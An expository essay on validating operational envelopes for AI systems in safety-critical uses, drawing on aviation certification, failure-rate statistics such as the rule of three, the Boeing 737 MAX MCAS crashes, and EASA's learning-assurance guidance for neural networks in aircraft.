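# Validated operational envelopes for AI models in life-or-death decisions

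## What an operational envelope is and what it takes to validate one

An operational envelope is a stated set of conditions within which evidence shows that a system works well enough for its use. The idea comes from aviation, where engineers establish the speeds, loads and altitudes at which an aircraft flies safely, and pilots stay within them. Developers of driverless vehicles use a similar concept, the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of operating conditions, such as weather, place and speed, that they designed the vehicle to handle. Unlike an ODD, an envelope requires evidence that the system works well enough in the stated conditions. Validation produces that evidence by showing that the system does what its real use requires, rather than that it meets its written specification.

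AI models now steer cars, read medical scans and help soldiers choose targets, and an error in any of these tasks can kill. Regulators hold aircraft makers to a tested envelope. It is far from settled whether anyone could hold the makers of these models to one, and the answer depends a good deal on what an envelope claim has to contain.

### The flight envelope

Embry-Riddle's university textbook chapter *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts* draws the envelope as a graph of airspeed against load factor. Load factor is lift divided by weight, which is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. On the slow side, the wing stalls and can no longer supply the lift. The structure sets the top and bottom limits, which for a large airliner are usually lift of about 2.5 times its weight upwards and 1.0 times downwards. A never-exceed speed sets the limit on the fast side. Beyond it, the aircraft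 has left its demonstrated envelope and may be damaged or go out of control.

These limits depend on one another. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at about 141 knots in the 60-degree turn. Separate ranges for speed and load would therefore allow combinations that the aircraft cannot fly. The graph also holds for only one weight.

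US airworthiness rules for airliners (eCFR) require the maker to show that the structure is strong enough at every combination of speed and load factor on and within the envelope's boundary, at each critical altitude and across the range of weights. The structure must carry the largest load expected in service without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load for three seconds without failing. The airframe on the test rig must match the approved design, and Embry-Riddle notes that the maker may not strengthen it to pass the test.

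The rules also cover recovery when an aircraft strays outside its envelope. After a speed warning, and allowing for reaction time, a pilot of ordinary skill must be able to bring the speed back down without exceeding the structural limits. So that the crew knows the limits, the eCFR's *Operating Limitations and Information* covers speeds, weight and balance, altitude and temperature, load factors and permitted kinds of operation.

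Engineers establish a wing's strength by looking for the worst points of the envelope and testing or calculating there, not by flying a random sample of trips. This works because loads follow known physics and change smoothly, so a wing that holds at the worst points can be trusted between them.

### The parts of a claim

A complete claim for a system that makes decisions has seven parts. The table lists them for an airliner's structure and for a hypothetical AI model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and clears normal scans without a doctor.

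| Part of the claim | Airliner structure | Invented X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Speeds, load factors, altitudes, weights | Adults, frontal images, two named scanner types |
| What counts as a failure | Harmful deformation or breakage | The model clears a scan on which three radiologists see a collapsed lung |
| Maximum failure rate | No rate; a safety factor of 1.5 does this work | 1 in 1,000 scans that show a collapsed lung |
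| Statistical confidence | None; proof rests on physics and tests at the worst points | 95% |
| Check that detects leaving the conditions | Speed warning | Software that reads age and scanner type and flags odd images |
| Action on leaving | The pilot slows down | The scan goes to a radiologist |
| Version tested | The approved design | One model file with its settings and image-processing software |

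Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use a shorter list, in which a reliability claim needs a failure definition, an envelope and evidence, and is invalid if any of them is missing. The longer list separates things that are easy to confuse, especially the failure rate and the confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying automated control policies from test runs, also separates these two. The rate expresses how much risk the user will tolerate, while the confidence covers the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. A developer can be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in ten cases, and the model may still be far too dangerous to use.

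The definition of failure should be questioned more than it usually is. Pan and colleagues apply their scheme to self-driving cars tested on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019, with 479 failures across four companies. "Failure" means a disengagement, when the car leaves self-driving mode. Companies had to report these, so the data exist. But the count omits dangerous driving during which nobody took over, and a disengagement need not lead to a crash. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework that nobody has yet validated in practice, separates failure from harm by splitting expected loss into three factors, each of which needs its own evidence: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. Multiplying these factors still leaves out harm that a system causes while working as its makers intended.

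The check during use is called a runtime monitor. It is often combined with abstention, in which the model declines to decide a case and passes it to a person or a fallback system. For example, the X-ray model might pass a blurred image to a radiologist. Pan and colleagues count a well-judged abstention as reliable behaviour. That seems right, but a model that abstains on every scan never fails, so a useful claim would also include the share of cases that the model hands over.

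A model usually abstains when its own confidence is low, so abstention depends on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the X-ray model assigns 90% confidence to its readings of a thousand scans and is right on about 900 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated model can still fail to separate easy cases from hard ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

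### Three thousand clean trials

Testers cannot identify a worst-case condition in which to test a neural network. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, cites a network that labelled a panda a gibbon and concludes that someone can always find a counterexample. A single failed test therefore shows little about whether the system is good enough, so testers have to count failures over many cases.

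Suppose that a model fails on each case with probability p, independently of the other cases. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If the testers see a clean run, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact formula requires 29 clean trials for a bound below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

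The number of failure-free trials needed grows tenfold each time the target failure rate falls by a factor of ten. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that about three billion runs without a failure are needed for a target of one failure in a billion, the order of reliability that regulators ask of an airliner's most critical systems. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 1,000, and testers who have seen one failure need roughly 4,700 trials in total to bring the bound back below 1 in 1,000.

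A small sample without failures is weak evidence of safety. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) discusses software agents that are allowed to act unattended after ten clean approvals. By the same formula, ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%. Even a low failure rate adds up over many actions. At 0.5% per action, a thousand unattended actions bring five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one.

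The developer must also choose which scans to count. The invented claim above concerns scans that show a collapsed lung. If one scan in a hundred does, the developer must collect about 300,000 scans to find 3,000 that test the claim. Counting every scan would require far fewer scans, but the result would be nearly worthless. For a condition present in one scan in 2,000, a model that cleared every patient would meet an error limit of 1 in 1,000 while missing everyone who had the condition. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the stricter count in a lower-stakes field, and all 2,995 of its error-free trials are critical items.

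Groups of patients raise the same difficulty. Drug-safety specialists use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it applies to subgroups by age and sex. If a side effect never appears in a trial of 3,000 patients, the upper bound on its overall risk is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If only 150 of those patients were over eighty, the bound for that age group is 3/150, or 1 in 50.

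### Why the conditions of use are the hard part

More funding can pay for more trials, but a larger sample doesn't ensure that the formula's other assumptions hold. The trials must also be independent and come from the conditions of use.

Wiesbrock illustrates the difficulty with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Neither has made a mistake, but in Germany, where there are about four cats to every three dogs, the program would get 90.7% right. Testing ten thousand images in the same proportions as before would only make each tester more confident in a figure that is wrong for Germany.

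Wiesbrock's remedy is a probabilistic model of the ODD. Engineers list every condition a system may meet, estimate how often each occurs and describe how the conditions depend on one another. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases from the result. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on obstacle detection for driverless trains. Making the assumption explicit is a real gain, but engineers still have to know the frequencies. The deadliest combinations are often rare, and the frequencies of rare combinations are the hardest to estimate. The three-billion-run figure also depends on knowing the mix of cases exactly.

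Test cases can also lack independence for more ordinary reasons. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against treating the pages of one bank statement as separate trials, because they share a layout and tend to succeed or fail together. Three thousand X-rays from one scanner may not be independent for the same reason. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* describes a subtler problem, which is that the failure-free record comes from actions a person reviewed, while the operator wants to know the failure rate without review.

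Even a representative test sample stops being representative if the cases a model is used on change. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones on which developers trained or tested the model. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent some groups of patients. It becomes more likely to miss a cancer or call it benign on non-white skin. Statisticians can keep some guarantees under particular kinds of shift, but the plain 3/n bound holds only for the mix of cases from which the test sample was drawn.

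Khlaaf, who wrote the paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, has a deeper objection to failure rates. Engineers can measure how often a hardware part breaks because hardware wears out at random, but software fails systematically. A design flaw produces the same failure whenever the right trigger appears, and counting failures as if they were random does little to uncover the flaw. I think the 3/n rule still applies, because the randomness it needs is in which cases arrive.

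A program that always fails on the same inputs still has a definite failure rate over a given mix of cases. The objection matters when the mix changes. If those inputs become common, the failure rate can rise suddenly, and every copy of the model fails in the same way.

### Why a general-purpose language model is harder

Engineers know the equations that govern a wing. They have no such equations for a single-purpose image classifier, but it takes one kind of input and returns one of a few labels, so testers can at least collect images and mark the answers right or wrong. A general-purpose language model accepts any text. The same model may get a nurse's question about a drug dose, a frightened patient's description of chest pain and a request to summarise a contract, and no one can predict the proportions. Users also change what they ask as they learn what the model can do.

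There is also no written specification to check the answers against. The underlying problem, according to Khlaaf, is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Testers have to decide what counts as a failure for each use, and they may disagree. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer based on invalid reasoning as a failure, but they also warn that the reasoning a model displays may be a justification made up afterwards.

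The third difficulty is that developers replace their leading models within months, and the model is only one component of what a hospital or an army would use. Srivastava argues that testers should evaluate the configured system, which includes the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Pan and colleagues want engineers to retest the affected parts whenever any of these components changes. If a specialist needs ten minutes to grade an answer, grading 3,000 answers takes 500 hours, and that covers only one use and one version. Srivastava proposes giving each piece of evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a small change invalidates only some of the evidence. For a language model, however, it is often unclear which evidence still holds after a change.

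Much of this difficulty comes from trying to validate the model for everything at once. Khlaaf argues that most algorithm audits do this by examining a system's general properties and ignoring its operational envelope. Without a defined envelope, Khlaaf argues, general-purpose models have so many possible applications that their risk is impossible to evaluate. Aviation regulators instead certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate exists for vehicles in general. Similarly, driving safely on a motorway in clear weather doesn't show that a car can handle city streets or a storm.

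The proposal is to carry the ODD over from vehicles to AI systems of every kind. Khlaaf replaces road and weather conditions with five categories:

- the application or field of use;
- the users and other people involved, including those whose data the system processes;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data or the interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
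- assets, such as data, equipment and money.

Assessors consider the categories in combination, list the hazards and rank each by severity and likelihood. They repeat this for every intended use. This would push testers towards domain-specific evaluation, which uses tests built from the tasks, cases and consequences of errors in one field.

Khlaaf's approach is a good way to find out what to test, but it falls well short of a validated envelope. Several of its categories describe who might be harmed, which a runtime monitor can't measure the way a car can measure its speed or detect rain. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods to future work, so the approach specifies neither a failure rate nor the confidence in that rate.

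### Limits that evidence can lift

Whoever defines an envelope must also decide what to do about uses outside it. A capability-based limit depends on measured reliability and would be lifted if the evidence became good enough. A hospital might bar the X-ray model from reading children's scans because nobody has tested it on children, then allow it after a successful test. A policy-based prohibition applies regardless of measured reliability. A country might let only human judges impose prison sentences, even if software made fewer mistakes, because it believes a person should answer for the decision.

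The two limits can forbid the same thing at a given time, but they differ when test results improve, because better results can lift a capability-based limit. That limit is only as definite as the claim that would lift it. If the hospital never settles which failures count, how many it will accept and which version of the model they apply to, the developer has no test to pass, and somebody must decide at their own discretion whether to keep or lift the ban on children's scans.

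## How airliners are certified, and the 737 MAX

Tests at the worst points of the flight envelope show that an airliner's structure will hold, but not that its computers, sensors and hydraulics will work, because these can fail in calm air at an ordinary speed. The way regulators certify these systems is a closer model for AI than the way they certify a wing, because the systems are complex and much of their behaviour comes from software. Makers must show that a catastrophic failure will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, which is longer than anyone has ever tested an aircraft. The Boeing 737 MAX passed this process, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other.

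### From hazard to permitted probability

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the method. Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out what would happen to the aircraft, crew and passengers if each one stopped or went wrong. They then put each outcome into one of five severity classes, which determines how often that outcome may occur. The last column of the table adds the matching level in DO-178, the industry standard for airborne software.

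| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | B |
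| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours. The figure therefore rests on rough estimates and an assumed number of failures. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, the FAA does not accept a calculation that it almost never will as sufficient proof. Under a separate FAA rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

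Engineers usually show that a design meets its limit without observing the catastrophe. They draw a fault tree, which starts from the catastrophe and works back to the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes only if both fail in the same hour. The probability of a crash in any given hour is 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. Testers need to establish only the rate for a single pump, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours spread over many pumps. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers also look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both.

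Software has no wear rate to put into such a tree, and complex software has too many states for anyone to test them all. The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", meaning planned checks to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. The checks are stricter where a failure would be more severe, ranging from level E, where the standard requires nothing, to level A. At level A, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Their tests must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

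A software level therefore records how carefully people worked, and nobody knows how to convert it into a failure rate. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes DO-178's conclusion that the available methods of estimating error probabilities could not be trusted to the degree that certification requires, so DO-178 set no numerical requirement for software errors.

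Flight tests confirm the envelope. Test pilots fly the aircraft to the edges of the envelope, into stalls and up to its highest speeds, and check that it handles as the engineers predicted. They also test some failures in the air or in a simulator to see whether the effects are as mild as assumed in the hazard assessment. The limits and emergency procedures then go into the flight manual.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

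Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating a failure rate of one per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 340,000 years to fly that many hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 340. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could fail.

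Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion for software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They first treated a program as a black box, where testers feed it inputs and check its outputs without looking inside. They set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

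Running the tests faster than real time is of limited help, because flight-control software reads its inputs about ten times a second, or 36,000 times per flight hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a day, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing would shrink to 16 months. Computers have become far cheaper since then. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but the result then depends on whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

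Researchers have tried to shorten testing by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli apply this method to data from six programs. Even on the generous assumption that the trend continues all the way down, finding the last bug that must be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Progress slows because the easy bugs appear first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini find that total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and only another long failure-free run would show that it had not.

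Another approach is to combine test results with what engineers believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an initial degree of belief. For an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in a thousand of surviving a million. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must either watch the program run that long without failing or be nearly convinced of its reliability from the start. That initial belief would need its own evidence, and past success with the same development method provides little. If all ten earlier projects met their target, a similar calculation gives the next one an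 11/12 chance of meeting its own.

Redundancy works well for pumps, and it looked like the most promising way around this problem for software. Three teams write separate programs to one specification, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Even slight dependence makes the calculation badly wrong, and tests are unlikely to reveal it. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably produce none, yet the system is hundreds of times worse than the independence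 calculation suggests.

How much testing can show depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. These results therefore set no universal limit, and Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who have taken one from their work. For an airliner's flight controls, though, feasible testing falls short of the target by several orders of magnitude.

Engineers have drawn opposite conclusions from that gap. Some think that failure probabilities for design faults are meaningless and that demanding them encourages self-deception. Others have defended DO-178's reliance on good practice on the grounds that these probabilities can't feasibly be measured. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, because anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already claiming that it makes accidents less likely. They want regulators to state openly how much confidence the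 evidence supports and let society decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The FAA's best reply is the service record, because the agency judges that aircraft certified with these figures and fail-safe design have been acceptably safe. That record is good evidence for familiar kinds of system but much weaker evidence for a new function with no history.

### What certification relies on instead

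No one can test an airliner for long enough to show that it is safe, so certifiers also rely on other evidence. Some of that evidence is unavailable for conventional software, and even more of it is unavailable for a trained model.

Engineers can trust a wing between its worst-case points because they know the physics, and this is the strongest support for relying on mechanical parts. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no equivalent, because a tiny change in input can make a program behave quite differently. Trained models have the same weakness.

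A trained model is harder to trace to its requirements than conventional software. A reviewer of a flight-control program can take a requirement such as "do not move the tail if the sensors disagree", find the lines that implement it and read them. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training has adjusted together. A reviewer can trace the code that runs the network, but no identifiable group of those numbers corresponds to "recognise a collapsed lung". Often, nobody has written a requirement that covers the whole task either.

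Developers can still use redundancy in principle, but two models trained on similar data are likely to fail on the same cases, as the 27 programs did. A developer therefore cannot multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail. A monitor that works on a different principle is more likely to fail independently of the model it checks.

Control of the development process carries over more easily to AI models, because developers can document their data, training runs, tests and changes as thoroughly as any software team. But how much this helps is uncertain even for ordinary code. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that two decades of experience had produced little hard evidence about how well recommended practices work.

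Building a service history takes time and a stable design. Aircraft makers can carry much of a record forward because they change only a few parts. Retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour on any input, including those it used to handle well. Frequent replacement also leaves each version little time to accumulate a record.

### How MCAS passed

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. The engines and housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

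*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the original design of MCAS. The system pushed the nose down when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two sensors was enough. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches.

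Boeing considered the possibility that MCAS would act when it should not, and classed this hazard as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The FAA's rule against single failures applies to catastrophic outcomes, so with a "major" rating Boeing could let one sensor trigger the system.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily notice the unwanted movement, counter it immediately and, if it continued, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim motor. Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator, where its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the control column, saw the trim wheel turn and watched the nose drop.

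But the engineers did not simulate the cause, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Such a fault also corrupts the airspeed and altitude readings and can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The test pilots had one problem to diagnose, while a crew with a bad sensor would face several at once. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

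Manufacturers carry out the safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts, and US law lets the FAA delegate some approvals to a manufacturer's own employees. Delegation gives the agency expertise it would struggle to hire, but those employees work for a company with delivery deadlines to meet. The House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) accused Boeing of withholding crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, most of whom did not know that MCAS existed. The committee's later report, quoted in Business Jet Traveler, also blamed the FAA for failing in its oversight.

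Delegation explains only part of the failure. The FAA's guidance was for manufacturers to assume that pilots would act immediately, and Boeing's assumptions were consistent with it. A fully independent examiner who followed that guidance might have approved the same rating.

### Two crashes

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 20 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The stick shaker went off, and the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

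A different crew had the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They eventually switched off the electric trim, switched it back on and saw the problem return. They then switched it off for the rest of the flight and landed safely.

The FAA's first remedy also relied on pilots. On November 7 it ordered crews to follow a revised runaway-stabilizer procedure while Boeing worked on the software. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 59 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the cut-out switches and, according to the flight data, used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. The crash killed all 157 people on board, bringing the death toll from the two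 crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later.

### The return to service

The FAA (2020) identified seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve before the MAX could fly again. The new software compares both sensors, so a bad reading from one no longer sets off MCAS. The system can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too far, and it must stop while the pilots can still control pitch with the column. The sensor-disagreement alert, which originally worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, now works on every aircraft. New maintenance checks address the kind of calibration error that preceded the Lion Air crash.

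Most importantly, the FAA changed the standard to require that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found another very unlikely computer failure that would have needed a fast response. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops the false command this failure would cause. It also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots received new training.

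Leeham News' *Pontifications* reported that European regulators had signalled they would probably require a third angle-of-attack reading, calculated from other data. When two sensors disagree, the disagreement is enough to keep MCAS from acting on a false reading, but it doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A third source would help a crew work out which instruments to believe.

The FAA kept every approval of the MCAS changes for itself, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. They also analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. Even if all those test hours had been free of failures and representative of airline service, the 3/n rule would only put the failure rate below about one in 1,300 hours, so nearly all the confidence in the redesign comes from its structure.

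### An untested assumption about people

MCAS followed its design on both accident flights. The mistake was in Boeing's hazard assessment, which treated a dangerous failure as manageable because it assumed pilots would recognise one clear fault and respond at once. Airline pilots instead faced several confusing alerts, and most had never heard of the system that was moving the tail. The stated envelope was wrong because nobody had tested whether real crews would do what the analysis required with all the alarms sounding.

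Assumptions about people are also hard to confirm at the required level. Suppose a sensor fails in the dangerous way once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep crashes from this cause below one in a billion hours, fewer than one crew in 10,000 could get the response wrong. Showing this by the 3/n rule would require 30,000 crews to face the fault unexpectedly in a simulator and all handle it correctly. A much smaller trial could still have exposed a bad assumption. If half of all crews mishandled the full set of alarms, a trial of five crews would have a 97% chance of including at least one that did.

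The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop proper methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which partly follows this recommendation, manufacturers should now check that crews will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. They should also consider what happens if crews act late or not at all. The FAA still regards the probability of crew error as impossible to quantify. Once specialists judge that a warning is recognisable and the workload manageable, manufacturers may treat the pilot's response as successful in the safety analysis.

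## Neural networks in aircraft

Reviewers can't trace a trained network's behaviour to written requirements, so regulators need different evidence before they let one do a safety-related job in an aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has said that, to provide this evidence, developers should state the conditions for which they built the network, show that their data and tests cover those conditions, and detect when the aircraft leaves them. Engineers have come fairly close to doing this for a small network that takes a few measured quantities as input, but they are much further from doing it for one that processes camera images.

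### EASA's scheme

EASA's 2024 guidance separates the operating conditions for a whole system, called the operational domain (OD), from those for the part containing the AI model, called the operational design domain (ODD). For example, a landing aid's OD might include night landings even though its camera model's ODD is limited to daylight, because the system switches to a radio beam after dark. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA gives developers little help in deriving the ODD from the OD, or the network from the ODD.

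EASA extends development assurance to the trained part of the system and calls this "learning assurance". Developers check that their data are correct and represent the ODD, control the training, and test the trained model on data kept out of training. They then install the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again. They have to show that the model reaches a specified level of performance, generalises to new data and stays robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA accepts that developers may not be able to understand the model's inner workings well enough to meet every objective, and expects them to deal with the remaining risk separately.

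How thorough the evidence must be depends partly on how much authority the AI has. The table follows the 2024 guidance and a later summary (EASA, 2026) that adds a level 0.

| Authority level | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|
| 0 | The AI only gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | A person decides and acts with the AI's support |
| 2 | The AI can choose and carry out actions, while a person oversees them and can override any of them |
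| 3A | The AI decides and acts, and a person monitors it remotely |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts with no person involved |

EASA also restricts how much may depend on a neural network. It will initially accept no models that learn from labelled examples at software levels A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. Models that learn from unlabelled data may go no higher than level D. EASA imposes these limits because methods for meeting the hardest objectives don't exist yet and operators have little experience with the guidance. It intends to revisit the limits as experience grows. They are therefore based on capability, but loosely defined, because "experience" is not a test that a developer can pass.

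### Where the rules stand

The guidance is not binding. EASA began turning it into rules in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, a proposal that contains general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposal covers authority levels 1 and 2 and, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), also aims to encourage controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. A second proposal, expected in 2026 according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), is meant to adapt the general framework to each branch of aviation. The plan in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules to amend, from airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers.

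Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on September 10 that EASA had not yet answered them or issued the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that extends the scheme to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track (quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*). Taken strictly, that objection would exclude a neural network however well it performed in tests.

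A joint industry group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing the detailed method, a process standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The group put it out for consultation in 2025, and engineers applying it in 2026 still described it as unfinished.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Developers can test a frozen model and install exactly what they tested. A model that keeps learning no longer matches the tested version after its first update, so someone would have to keep producing evidence of its safety while it is in service.

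Approvals lag behind the guidance. Airlines already use AI to support their operations, but *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that AI has yet to move beyond decision support. EASA's September 2026 summary lists guidance, a rule proposal and research, but no approved system. At a conference that month, EASA showed ten systems chosen from 50 submissions. According to Ryan, one helps crews compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

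### Weighing a helicopter

Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight. Their weight is currently estimated by a deliberately pessimistic sum of the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate would improve terrain warnings and show engineers when to retire worn parts. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) trained a network on data from Airbus's fleet to estimate the weight during takeoff. They assume the estimator needs software level C, the highest that EASA will initially accept.

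The network estimates the aircraft's weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It reads each parameter twice a second for 25 steps, which gives 350 input values. The operational design domain (ODD) sets a permitted range for each parameter, and engineers can narrow a range where they have little data or the network performs badly. Fixed rules check the inputs against the ODD, and the system marks the estimate as invalid if they fall outside it.

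No known formula links these inputs to the weight, so the engineers cannot specify the correct output for each input and instead specify average performance. The mean error must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight, and on the test data it was 1.9%. The network must also account for more than 80% of the variation in weight, and it accounted for 84.9%.

These figures come from a limited sample, so the engineers add a requirement about the whole ODD. With at least 99% probability, the true mean error must lie within 5% of the measured one. (That is 5% of the error itself, so a measured 3% could mean a true 3.15%.) If MAE is the mean error and σ the standard deviation of the individual errors, the number of test samples n must satisfy

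n > (2.576 × σ / (0.05 × MAE))²

where 2.576 is the number of standard errors that corresponds to 99% confidence. For this network the answer is 1,811 samples, and the test set has 2,110. The engineers also redrew their results at random 10,000 times to see how far the average moved. This put the mean error below 2% with 99% confidence.

The next step was to show that the installed network was the same as the one tested. The trained model and the version on the aircraft's processor had to produce identical outputs, down to the last bit. Eight of nine configurations passed. The ninth failed because its processor rounded some calculations differently.

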